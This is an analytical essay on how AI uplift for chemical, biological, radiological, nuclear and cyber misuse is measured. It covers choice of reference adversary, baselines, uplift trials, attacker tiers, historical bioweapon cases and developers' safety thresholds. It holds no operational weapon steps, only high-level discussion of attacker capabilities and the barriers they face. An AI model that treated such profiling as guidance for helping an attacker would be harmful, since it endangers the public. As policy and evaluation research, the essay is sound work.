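# Which adversary AI uplift should be measured against: novice, terrorist group or state programme

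## What uplift is and why it depends on who is helped

Uplift is the extra ability to do harm that a person or organisation gains from an AI system, over what they could do without it. In debates about AI misuse, the worry is that a general-purpose model, such as the large language models behind chatbots, could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. AI developers and some government institutes try to estimate uplift before a model's release, and developers use the estimates to decide what safeguards the model needs. Most of the evidence on uplift concerns biology.

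*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for experiments on AI, collects differing definitions of uplift. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, counts any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute defines uplift in terms of harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out. OpenAI has used the word for improvements from one model version to the next, with no human involved. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) define CBRN uplift as an increase in the ability of someone who is not an expert. On that definition an expert cannot receive uplift, however much the model helps. This suits anyone who has already decided which adversaries to worry about, but that decision needs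 an argument, which a definition does not provide.

### A difference between two conditions

Every uplift figure compares what an actor achieves with the AI system against a baseline, which is what the actor achieves with only the other tools allowed.

Without a baseline, an experiment can show that a model gives out alarming information but not that the model added anything. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes an early case from 2023, in which Soice and colleagues had three small groups of students with no scientific training use chatbots to see how far they could get in planning a biological attack. The students found a good deal, and the researchers drew worrying conclusions. But no comparison group used an ordinary search engine, so nobody could say how much the chatbots had contributed.

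Measured uplift also depends on the baseline. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, describes how some developers compare a new model with the tools available today and others with those of a fixed past year. If the baseline moves, each model's uplift over its predecessors can look small even as the people using the models become steadily more capable. A fixed baseline avoids this problem but becomes outdated. An adversary in 2026 can instead use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and a baseline of 2021 or 2023 tools leaves out most of them.

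The other choice is the reference actor, the kind of adversary whose uplift a study or threshold measures. A novice has little or no training in the relevant science. A trained scientist has a degree and practical experience in the field but acts without a state's resources. A terrorist group is a non-state organisation that can pool people, money and skills for an attack. A state programme is a weapons effort with government money, facilities, staff and legal protection.

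Developers often leave this choice vague. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reviewed the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that some profile adversaries in fair detail, some only label them, and some don't describe them at all. The same policies aim for realistic testing, but Zhang objects that realism is "an actor-relative property", meaning that a test can be realistic only as an imitation of a particular actor.

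### One model, three actors

An example with invented figures shows how much the choice of adversary matters. Suppose three actors try to build the same weapon, and each gains access to the same AI model.

| Actor (invented figures) | Success without the model | Success with the model | Ratio | Gain in percentage points | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1% | 3% | 3.0 | 2 | none |
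| Trained scientist | 20% | 40% | 2.0 | 20 | none |
| State programme | 95% | 96% | 1.01 | 1 | half |

Relative uplift is the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it. On that measure the novice gains most, the scientist gains less and the state programme hardly gains at all. Absolute uplift is the rise in the success rate in percentage points, and on that measure the scientist gains far more than the other two. If the measure is time saved, the state programme gains most and the other two gain nothing. An analyst could therefore truthfully name any of the three as the one the model helps most.

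The baseline limits how high the ratio can go. No help could push the state programme's ratio above 100/95, or about 1.05, while the novice's could in principle reach 100. A ranking by ratio is therefore partly a ranking of how badly the actors were doing without help. Dividing 100 by the percentage-point gain gives the number of attempts needed for each extra success, which is 50 for novices, 5 for scientists and 100 for state programmes. There might conceivably be 50 novices attempting any one weapon, but there are not 100 state programmes doing so.

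Medical statisticians have met this problem too. *Absolute vs. relative effects* (Andersen, 2021) points out that if a treatment works and groups of patients start from different baselines, the conclusion about which group benefits more depends on whether the effect is measured as a ratio or an absolute difference. In one trial of blood-pressure treatment that Andersen reanalysed, the ratios were fairly constant across low-risk and high-risk patients, while the absolute differences varied. In a trial of adrenaline for cardiac arrest, the ratios varied a lot and the absolute differences much less. Andersen also looked at 28 published trials with yes-or-no outcomes and found that 26 had compared their subgroups on only one scale.

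The standard guidance for reporting medical trials, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, recommends reporting both the ratio and the absolute difference when the outcome is yes or no. One reason is that clinicians and lay people tend to overestimate an effect when they see only the ratio. Another is that a large ratio on a rare outcome may matter little for public health. The first reason also applies to uplift. The second needs more care, because a rare outcome in a medical trial usually harms one patient, while a successful attack with a biological weapon could harm thousands, so a difference of two percentage points may matter a great deal.

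Neither scale measures speed. An experiment that recorded only success and failure would show the state programme's gain of one percentage point but not its halved timetable, which a government racing a rival might value far more.

The table also omits the damage that follows from success. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, expect states to gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level. But they think even modest gains could have greater "absolute significance" when combined with specialist staff, proprietary data and advanced facilities. This is a claim about the consequences of the gains, not their size in percentage points, by which the state programme in the example also comes last. Testing it would require estimates of how often each kind of actor tries and how much harm each could do.

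### Two opposite reasons for a small gain

In the example, the novice gains only two points and the state programme only one. The state programme gains little because it could already do the task. The novice mostly still cannot do it, because good instructions are of limited use to someone who has no laboratory and cannot tell when a step has gone wrong.

Gupta and colleagues relied on both reasons when choosing participants for their study. They excluded people with no technical education, assuming they could not act on a model's guidance, and people of medium or high skill, assuming they already knew enough to plan or carry out an attack. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the study could not check them because it tested neither group. They also argue that including experts would inflate the measured effect. This is hard to follow, because experts would be in both groups of a controlled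 comparison and would lower the average gain if they had nothing to learn. Their better argument is that most developers' safety frameworks focus on people who could not otherwise pose a credible threat.

The reason an actor gains little matters because it affects whether the gain could grow. An actor who cannot use the help today may start to benefit once models explain better or somebody supplies the missing laboratory. An actor already at the ceiling has no room to improve with that weapon, but a harder or entirely new weapon would lower the baseline, and then even a state programme might have a lot to gain.

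*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues that the size of an information hazard depends on who receives the information. The paper predates the current worry about chatbots and is about whether scientists should publish risky research. It follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in defining an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The same finding can be dangerous if a rogue state knows it and harmless if a would-be bioterrorist does, because money, time, equipment and practical skill limit who can act on it. For example, one person could exploit a flaw in banking software, but only something like a state could act on even perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons.

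I think this is compatible with the idea that strong actors gain little because they already have the knowledge, although the two seem to conflict, because the gain depends on whether the information is what the actor lacks.

A state with laboratories and staff may need only one more insight to build a weapon, while a terrorist with the same insight would still have many other gaps to fill. Lewis and colleagues compare the process to a puzzle in which the pieces hardest to discover carry the greatest hazard. Publicising even an easy finding can be risky, because although a few sophisticated actors would discover it anyway, a large number of unsophisticated ones might never do so alone. The paper therefore supports worry about both states and amateurs, depending on how hard the information is to find and who is looking for it.

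Help may matter most to actors between the two ends. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology could benefit more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. This is plausible but may not hold in every field. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) expresses uplift as a ratio of expected success rates, and its simulated attacks show no strong correlation between attackers' capability and their uplift. These results come from a risk model rather than observations of attackers, but they are evidence against assuming that weaker actors always gain more in relative terms.

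### How researchers measure uplift

An uplift trial compares people who have an AI system with similar people who do not. In the best designs, researchers assign people to the two groups at random, so that a difference in results reflects the AI and not the sort of person who chooses to use it. A taxonomy from the Frontier Model Forum separates these trials from benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks for the model alone, and from red-teaming, in which people probe a model for dangerous behaviour. Unlike those methods, which show what a model can do, a trial shows what its users can do. Strictly speaking, its results apply only to users like the ones who took part, so the researchers' choice of participants determines the reference actor, even if they did not intend it to.

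Uplift depends on the task as much as on who is helped. In silico tasks are done on a computer or on paper, such as analysing a DNA sequence or working out why an experiment failed. Wet-lab tasks are physical laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices written and coding problems and found a roughly fourfold gain in accuracy. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks and found no significant gain in completing the core tasks. The two studies measured different things, so neither result should be read as a correction of the other. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reserves the phrase "real uplift" for a rise in practical competence, as distinct from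 knowledge.

The usual explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to convey in writing. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) divides it into three kinds. The first is knowledge that people could write down but have not. The second is bodily skill, which a learner has to acquire by trial and error or from a master. The third is collective and arises when experts from different disciplines work together. The paper cites an undergraduate in a biological engineering competition who hoped to get some laboratory experience alongside computer modelling but gave up on the laboratory after a few weeks because the project left no time to learn the basics.

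An AI model seems best able to supply the first kind, since it can be put into words. A novice lacks all three kinds. A trained scientist has the hands-on skills of one field, and a state programme can hire whole teams, so each has different gaps for the same written help to fill. The height of the barrier is disputed, and Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that argues people overstate it.

### Whose gain should count

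Uplift estimates are used to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level of AI ability at which a developer's framework or a law requires stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers speak of "significant" or "meaningful" uplift without specifying how much that is, so whether a model has reached the threshold is left to judgement.

Whether a model breaks a rule depends at least as much on the choice of actor. The invented model would break a rule against doubling a novice's chance of success, since it triples that chance. It would not break a rule against adding ten percentage points to a novice's chance, but it would break the same ten-point rule written for trained scientists. No model could break that rule if it were written for state programmes, because they had only five points left to gain.

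The developer of an open-weight model gets one chance at this decision, because nobody can recall the parameters after release. Before choosing a number, whoever sets a threshold therefore has to decide whose gain should determine whether a model is dangerous. So much of the data concerns novices because they are by far the easiest to recruit and test, but that is a poor reason to use their gain as the test of danger.

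## Describing the adversary: skill, resources and purpose

People who guard nuclear sites had to choose a reference actor long before AI developers did. A fence that stops a protester will not stop a trained assault team, and no operator can prepare for every conceivable attacker. Security agencies therefore describe the attackers they plan for in some detail. AI developers could do the same, although the agencies' categories need some changes before they suit the study of uplift.

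### The design basis threat

A design basis threat is a specified attacker that a site's defences must be able to withstand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has included such specifications in its rules since 1979 and expects operators to defend against these attackers "with high assurance". The current *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* of the Code of Federal Regulations describes attackers who are well trained, dedicated, ready to die and knowledgeable enough to find the equipment they want to hit. They may come in one group or several. They carry explosives and automatic weapons with silencers, and they have help from an insider, who may disable alarms or only pass on information. Most operators must also prepare for bombs in vehicles and boats, and for cyberattacks.

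This is far more than the word "terrorist" conveys. But the public text doesn't give the number of attackers, so an outside reader can't tell whether the force is five people or fifty.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises governments on how to write these specifications. Its guidance describes an adversary by motivation, intent and capabilities. Motivation might be money, ideology, a grievance or coercion. Intent is what the adversary means to do, such as steal material, sabotage a plant or embarrass the government. Capabilities include the number of people, how well they are organised, their skills and tools, and whether they have help from an insider. A country may write different specifications for different facilities and aims, which makes sense because a thief needs an escape route that a saboteur may not.

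The specified attacker need not be the worst one possible. The IAEA expects governments to leave some threats "beyond the design basis" and makes the state responsible for countering them, with support from the operator. Where to draw the line depends on cost, public confidence and intelligence about real attackers. AI developers have good reason to copy this division of responsibility. A developer that measures uplift only for novices has in effect placed terrorist groups and state programmes beyond its design basis. That may be defensible, but only if the developer says it has excluded those actors and somebody else takes responsibility for countering them.

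### Tiers of attacker in cybersecurity

Computer networks face everyone from bored teenagers to intelligence services, so cybersecurity planners tend to rank attackers on a ladder. In 2013 the Defense Science Board, in *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*, gave the US Department of Defense a ladder with six tiers:

| Tier | Who they are and what they can do |
|---|---|
| I | People who use malicious code that others wrote |
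| II | More experienced people who build their own tools from publicly known flaws |
| III | People who find and use unknown malicious code, often to steal data and sell it |
| IV | Well-funded criminal or state teams that discover new flaws and exploit them |
| V | States that create flaws by tampering with products during design, manufacture or supply |
| VI | States that combine hacking with spies, bribery and military means, and can do so at scale |

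The Board assumed that attackers in the top two tiers could spend billions of dollars and take years. In one of its examples, Soviet agents got sixteen bugged typewriters into American diplomatic buildings in Moscow and Leningrad between 1976 and 1984. The machines transmitted nearly every keystroke to a listening post. American engineers found the bugs only after another intelligence service tipped them off.

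The Board describes two behaviours that make attackers harder to place on the ladder. Strong attackers use the simplest method that will work, partly to hide among ordinary criminals, so a crude attack is weak evidence that the attacker lacks skill. States may employ outside groups as proxies and lend them better capabilities than they could develop alone. Such a group's baseline depends on its sponsor, so an analyst who looked only at the group's members would set it too low.

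*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of how to stop thieves from copying an AI model's parameters, sorts attacks into five levels of "operational capacity" (OC) and gives figures for them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reuses these levels for the theft of research secrets.

| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What they start with |
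|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing in place |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million, far less for an insider | Major infrastructure, or an insider's access |
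| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100, from a range of professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the best of them | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built over decades, plus state resources |

These levels describe operations, so one country can appear at more than one of them. The leading cyber nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. Describing a reference actor as "a state programme" is therefore incomplete without stating how much the state wants the result.

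The budgets can also mislead. RAND points out that a state reuses tools and access from earlier operations, so one more attack costs it much less than the same attack would cost a newcomer.

### What a single ladder merges

RAND acknowledges that its scale simplifies by reducing differences in attackers' funding, expertise, workforce, access and infrastructure to one number. By definition, each level includes the capacities of all lower levels.

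OC3 already fits that definition poorly. It contains well-resourced terrorist organisations and ten-person criminal syndicates, but also a single disgruntled employee who has much less money and skill and can simply open the files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat the original justification, that robust defence against either kind of attacker requires a similar investment. That reasoning is sensible for a security team deciding what to spend but poor for anybody measuring uplift, because the syndicate and the employee lack different things, and a model that helped one a great deal might be useless to the other.

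Chemical and biological weapons also require things that a hacker can mostly do without. At least eight dimensions matter: skill, money, people, time, facilities, access to materials, freedom from police attention, and purpose. Some can partly substitute for others. Money can hire staff and equip a laboratory, but a conspicuous purchase may attract the police, and hands-on skill takes a while to acquire however much money a group has. Time can make up for a lack of skill if the group can fail repeatedly without being noticed. How much of the rest an actor needs depends on its purpose, since a weapon that would be useless to an army may be enough to frighten a city.

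Three well-known biological efforts suggest that the eight dimensions don't rise and fall together. If they did, ranking adversaries on a single scale from novice to state would lose little information.

| | Aum Shinrikyo | 2001 anthrax letters (on the FBI's account) | Soviet programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Graduate scientists with little feel for growing bacteria | A career spent working with anthrax | Large teams of specialists |
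| Money | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Little needed | A state budget |
| People | A small team inside a large cult | One | Tens of thousands |
| Time | About five years | Weeks, after a long career | Decades |
| Facilities | Laboratories it built itself | The employer's | Dedicated institutes and factories |
| Materials | No effective anthrax strain | Access through work | State collections |
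| Freedom from police attention | Considerable until 1995 | A trusted employee | Complete at home, but hidden from foreign governments |
| Purpose | Mass killing | Disputed, perhaps to revive interest in a vaccine | Use in a major war |

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese doomsday cult with tens of thousands of followers. Its biological weapons programme in the 1990s is the most extensive known outside a state, according to Bleek in *CNS Issue Brief*. The cult tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax but caused no known deaths, and Bleek concludes that repeated failure did not deter it. Its chemists succeeded in making the nerve agent sarin, which the cult used to kill 13 people on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

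Much of what outsiders know about the biological work comes from a research team under Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary. The team interviewed key members of the cult, including some on death row, according to NTI, an American non-profit concerned with weapons of mass destruction. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reported that Danzig explained the contrast by saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas an appropriately trained chemist can follow a recipe.

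The comparison is useful because one organisation, with the same leader, money and tolerance from the police, succeeded with one kind of weapon and failed with another. Different people ran the two efforts, so it is not a clean experiment. But it suggests that "has a science degree" is too vague a description of skill, and that a specification should name the field and the practical experience.

### The anthrax letters

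In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, had done it alone. Ivins died in 2008 before any trial, and in 2011 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from.

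If the FBI is right, one employee achieved what Aum, a rich cult, could not. The employer had already provided the training, laboratory, organism and trust, all of which Aum had to obtain for itself or do without. Any ranking of attackers by money and headcount would therefore put these two in the wrong order for biology.

The case also shows that the phrase "lone actor" gives little information about an adversary. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni sets Ivins aside before asking whether an angry loner with a high-school education could use an AI model's advice to make a weapon that causes mass casualties. Mauroni doubts it, and also asks why such a person wouldn't just buy a rifle. Both doubts are reasonable for that loner but have little force for someone in Ivins's position, who also works alone.

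The attacker's purpose was also surprising. Some of the letters named anthrax and others urged the reader to take penicillin, which is odd for someone trying to kill as many people as possible. An analyst who assumed that every capable attacker wants the largest death toll would have misjudged this one.

### The Soviet programme, and why money was not enough

The Soviet Union belongs at the top of any ranking of adversaries. Its biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, produced weapons, and continued in secret after the country signed the 1972 treaty banning them. Yet Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons proliferation who interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that such programmes have rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, however much they spent.

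Her explanation is that success depends more on specialised knowledge than on equipment, because living organisms are sensitive to their surroundings and to how people handle them, and so behave unpredictably. Much of that knowledge is tacit, and some of it is held by teams rather than by any one member. A programme therefore progresses only as fast as its people can create knowledge and pass it on to each other, which requires stable teams, free discussion and managers who tolerate bad news.

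Secrecy makes skill harder to build. A covert programme splits its staff into compartments, scatters its sites and limits who may talk to whom. These measures protect it from discovery but also stop its scientists from learning from one another. On this account, the dimensions can conflict, because an actor that avoids outside attention may end up less skilled as a result. Aum, a secretive organisation whose members were afraid to contradict their leader, fits this pattern.

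There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this argument to AI uplift. Historians can study only the programmes that came to light, and a small, competent one might have stayed hidden. Scientists in the programmes they studied also had to ask a colleague when they were stuck, whereas a secretive group could now put some of those questions to an AI model. That might relieve part of the problem Ben Ouagrham-Gormley identified, but the model would not give anyone hands-on skill or fix an organisation whose members are afraid. The number of people is therefore a weak guide to capability unless the specification also describes how they work together.

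### How often non-state plots have succeeded

The cases of Aum and the anthrax letters are famous partly because they are, according to Bleek, the only two known non-state attempts of their kind. The Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors database (POICN), built by researchers at the University of Maryland, is a broader record. It held 517 events from 1990 to 2017 when *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced it. Gupta and colleagues took the following counts from POICN, leaving out plots too vague to show a real intention and cases in which someone held a weapon only to make threats.

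| Type of weapon | Plots with apparent intent to release an agent | Plots that led to use | Plots that caused 100 or more casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 | 214 (55%) | 11 (3%) |
| Biological | 89 | 23 (26%) | 0 |
| Radiological | 42 | 3 (7%) | 0 |

The rows add up to 518, one more than the database's 517 events, so some plots probably appear under more than one heading. Four of the biological cases caused ten or more casualties, and one radiological case caused 50.

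None of the 89 plots caused 100 casualties, which is reassuring but doesn't mean the risk is zero. If every plot had the same independent chance of causing that many, the chance could be as high as about 3% and there would still be a one-in-twenty probability that none of the 89 did. For the 23 plots that led to use, the same calculation gives a chance of up to about 12%. These limits are rough because the plots were not really alike.

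War on the Rocks explained before the database's release that POICN covers only ideologically motivated incidents, not criminal or personal ones. This could exclude some of the most capable people. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, describes a newer version and a separate database of criminal cases, and reports that sophisticated biological work is extremely rare and limited to criminal activity involving insiders. Violent non-state actors in general lack significant chemical or biological skills.

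The newer version holds 593 events up to 2024, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. Only 28 of these used a biological agent, and every biological attack since 2011 has used a toxin rather than a living organism. At least 43% of the attacks took place during an active insurgency. Binder criticises analysts for having grouped insurgents with terrorists for decades, although insurgents often have more resources and a more stable place to work. "Terrorist group" is therefore another label that needs defining, since it could mean four people in a flat or an army that holds territory.

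Gupta and colleagues asked experts how likely each model-assisted plan was to succeed, and compared the answers with historical rates based on the POICN counts. For biological weapons, the thresholds were 26% for delivering the weapon and 4% for causing mass casualties. Since no biological plot had caused 100 casualties, they based the 4% on the four cases with ten or more. However, the attacker in their biological scenario was a lone individual with $7,500, while in Binder's figures formal groups account for 64% of events and individuals for only 14%. The study thus compared an individual's plans with a success rate that mostly reflects organisations. A rate for individuals alone would have matched the scenario better, but would have been very uncertain because there are so few cases.

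### A form for specifying an adversary

The form below turns the eight dimensions into questions and adds three suggested by the nuclear rules and the historical cases. The last column gives the answers for Gupta and colleagues' biological scenario, one of the more explicit specifications in the uplift literature. Anyone concerned with more than one actor needs a separate form for each, because an average of Ivins and Aum would not describe any real adversary.

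| Entry | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The goal, the motive and the smallest result that would satisfy the actor | At least 100 serious infections at a large public event; motive drawn from "incel" ideology |
| Skill | Field, training and practical experience, with a minimum and a maximum | At least one college-level course in microbiology or a related subject; no completed biology degree |
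| People | How many, and in what roles | One |
| Organisation | How they share knowledge, and who can overrule whom | Not applicable to a lone actor |
| Money | Budget for this operation, apart from anything already in place | $7,500 |
| Time | How long the actor can keep trying | Weeks or months, which graders were to bear in mind; participants had six hours to write a first plan |
| Facilities | What the actor already has, and what it must build or borrow | The plan had to explain how to get equipment |
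| Materials | What the actor can reach, including through an insider or a sponsor | The plan had to explain how to get them |
| Freedom from police attention | Who might notice, and how soon | Not assumed; experts estimated the chance of interdiction at each stage |
| Baseline tools | What the actor can use without the AI system under test | The internet, through an ordinary search engine |
| Beyond the specification | Which actors the study leaves out, and who is responsible for them | People with no relevant training and people with more than the maximum; nobody named as responsible |

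## Finding the actor that safety frameworks and laws name

A capability threshold usually describes its adversary in a sentence or two. Most large developers publish their thresholds in a safety framework, a document that describes what a dangerous model could do and how the company would respond. California requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so the meaning of a word like "novice" can now matter legally. But developers use these words differently, and several of the laws and codes that apply to developers name no particular adversary.

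### Five things to look for

To find the actor in a threshold, a reader needs to know who gets the help, their skills and resources, the baseline, and how much help meets the threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons that is good practice because it is unusually explicit. A model reaches it by giving "novice" actors enough help to create known biological or chemical threats.

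| Question | Answer in OpenAI's High threshold |
|---|---|
| Who gets the help? | "Novice" actors, whom the description of the risk places outside any state |
| How skilled are they? | "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" |
| What resources do they have? | Not stated |
| What is the baseline? | Unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 |
| How large must the help be? | "Meaningful", and enough to enable them to create the weapon |

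OpenAI puts "novice" in quotation marks in its High threshold and uses the word to mean someone with a basic relevant background. A trial whose participants had never studied biology would therefore test a weaker actor than the one in the threshold. If those participants gained nothing from the model, that would not show the model to be below High.

A quick search for "expert" can also mislead, because the word sometimes describes the help rather than the person receiving it. Amazon's threshold concerns expert-level instruction for non-experts, while OpenAI's next threshold up concerns someone who is already an expert.

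Thresholds often describe the size of the help in two ways: the help must be meaningful, and it must enable the actor to build the weapon. If a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 3%, that could be called meaningful, but it would be a stretch to say that the model enables novices to build the weapon. Thresholds also differ in the outcome they cover. OpenAI's High threshold covers only creating the weapon, while Anthropic and Amazon also require the actor to deploy it. A trial that ends when participants finish a laboratory task is therefore closer to OpenAI's wording than to the other two.

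### OpenAI's novices and experts

OpenAI's level above High is "Critical". A model reaches it if it enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", comparable to a new agent in the US health authorities' most dangerous class, or if it can complete the whole process "without human intervention" when connected to the right equipment. OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it releases a model at High, and at Critical it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

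The High threshold covers novices making known weapons and the Critical threshold covers experts making new ones, so neither covers an expert who gets much better at making a known weapon.

The framework's first version, from December 2023, had four levels, and its "Medium" level covered models that helped existing experts create known threats. The second version dropped the two lowest levels, including Medium. This simplified the framework, since a Medium rating had not prevented a model's release, but it also removed the only level written for experts creating known threats.

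In May 2026 OpenAI included experts again, in the lowest tier of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document it wrote to meet its obligations under California's law and the EU's code of practice. Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the High and Critical wording for biology and chemistry. Tier 1 covers models that offer little more than a search engine, and any model that "provides minor uplift or lowers barriers to experts". It isn't clear whether "minor" also applies to lowering barriers. If it does, a large gain for experts with known weapons has no tier, and if it doesn't, such a gain falls in Tier 1. The examples for Tier 1 include step-by-step guidance with specific parameters, which could help an expert a lot.

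The two documents also set different levels of harm. The *Preparedness Framework* covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The newer document's definition of systemic risk includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. An attack that kills 60 people is easier to carry out than one that kills thousands, so more kinds of actor could manage it. OpenAI nevertheless kept the same novice and expert in the newer document.

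Nuclear and radiological weapons get less precise treatment. OpenAI lists them as a research category and asks whether a model could help someone create a radiological threat, or get a nuclear one faster, "while remaining undetected". That condition excludes some actors, such as a state that builds its weapons openly, but the wording doesn't specify the actor's skill or resources.

This may change soon. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because models were nearing or reaching its thresholds, which mostly date from 2023. The old categories were still in use in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's safety documentation, which rates both models High for biology and chemistry.

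### Anthropic's graduates, state programmes and expert teams

Anthropic's lower threshold has been more stable than its upper one. Its earlier CBRN threshold covered models that could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" to obtain and deploy CBRN weapons. This class is broader than OpenAI's novices in one respect, because the degree need not be relevant, so a software engineer who last studied biology at school would qualify. The threshold also explicitly includes groups as well as individuals, though it doesn't mention money or laboratories.

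In March 2025 Anthropic added a much stronger actor. Its change log describes a new threshold for models that could "substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs" (Anthropic, 2026). This was unusual because it named state programmes and gave at least a rough idea of their resources. "Moderately resourced" excludes both the poorest programmes and those of the great powers.

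Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a full rewrite released in February 2026, no longer named state programmes and split its weapons thresholds into "non-novel" and "novel" chemical and biological weapons. The non-novel threshold still covered people with basic technical backgrounds. The novel threshold covered threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. A state programme could still fit that description, but so could a rich terrorist group that had recruited good scientists. The change helps study designers, who can recruit a team of scientists more easily than a state programme.

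Anthropic revised the novel threshold again in May 2026, in version 3.3, "to better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists that revision but no change to the non-novel threshold. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8 and was still the latest version listed on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026). A study designed around the February wording for novel weapons is worth checking against version 3.4, but a study of people with basic technical backgrounds, the group in the non-novel threshold, is less likely to be out of date.

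### Actors defined by resources, skill or nothing

Google DeepMind has switched from defining the actor by skill to defining it by resources. Its first framework, in May 2024, distinguished amateurs who might make known biological threats from experts, with a PhD or more, who might develop new ones. The 2025 wording covers uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" that leads to additional expected harm at a severe scale, and does not mention skill.

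Whether a historical attacker qualifies depends on the threshold. Aum Shinrikyo probably had too much money to count as the actor described in Google DeepMind's threshold, though its lack of skill with bacteria might qualify it under others. Bruce Ivins is harder to place, because it isn't obvious whether an employer's laboratory counts as the employee's resource.

Amazon names a "non-subject matter expert" in its CBRN threshold, which a model reaches only if its instruction is good enough for that person to "reliably produce and deploy" a CBRN weapon. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom work or worked at Amazon, compared six documents and found no other CBRN threshold that explicitly requires reliability. The condition is demanding, since a model that helped one novice in fifty to succeed would not meet it, even though such a model might worry a government a great deal.

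Amazon's phrase sets a maximum level of skill but no minimum. A recent biology graduate would have been too expert for the study by Gupta and colleagues, but is a natural example of the person described in Anthropic's lower threshold. Results for one company's "non-expert" therefore don't necessarily apply to the other's.

Meta's 2025 framework treated actors of low or moderate skill separately from highly skilled ones. Its new framework, published in 2026, uses a baseline that Gupta and colleagues quote as "textbooks, internet, existing AI". Because this baseline includes existing AI, it changes over time, whereas OpenAI's stays fixed at the tools of 2021.

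Microsoft's framework of February 2025 defines its CBRN capability as significant uplift to "an actor" who wants to develop and deploy a CBRN weapon. That actor could be a student or a ministry of defence. In August 2025, xAI instead set a numerical limit on how often its models may answer restricted queries. An uplift trial doesn't directly test whether a model meets that limit, because the limit concerns whether the safeguards work rather than how much the answers help anyone.

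### Laws and codes that leave the choice to developers

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, refers only to "malicious actors". Its description of CBRN risk, which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats almost word for word, includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for those actors or significantly increasing the impact they could achieve. Lower barriers matter mostly to people who could not otherwise attempt an attack, but greater impact could also come from people who were already capable. The Code therefore covers both groups and leaves each developer to define its own tiers.

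California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, does not specify who receives a model's help. The catastrophic risks it covers include a model providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon and so contributing materially to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, but "expert-level" describes the help, not the recipient. The law does contain something like a baseline, since it excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from sources other than AI models. But it leaves large developers to define their own thresholds in their frameworks, so a developer that writes only about novices also chooses which adversary it will be held to under the law.

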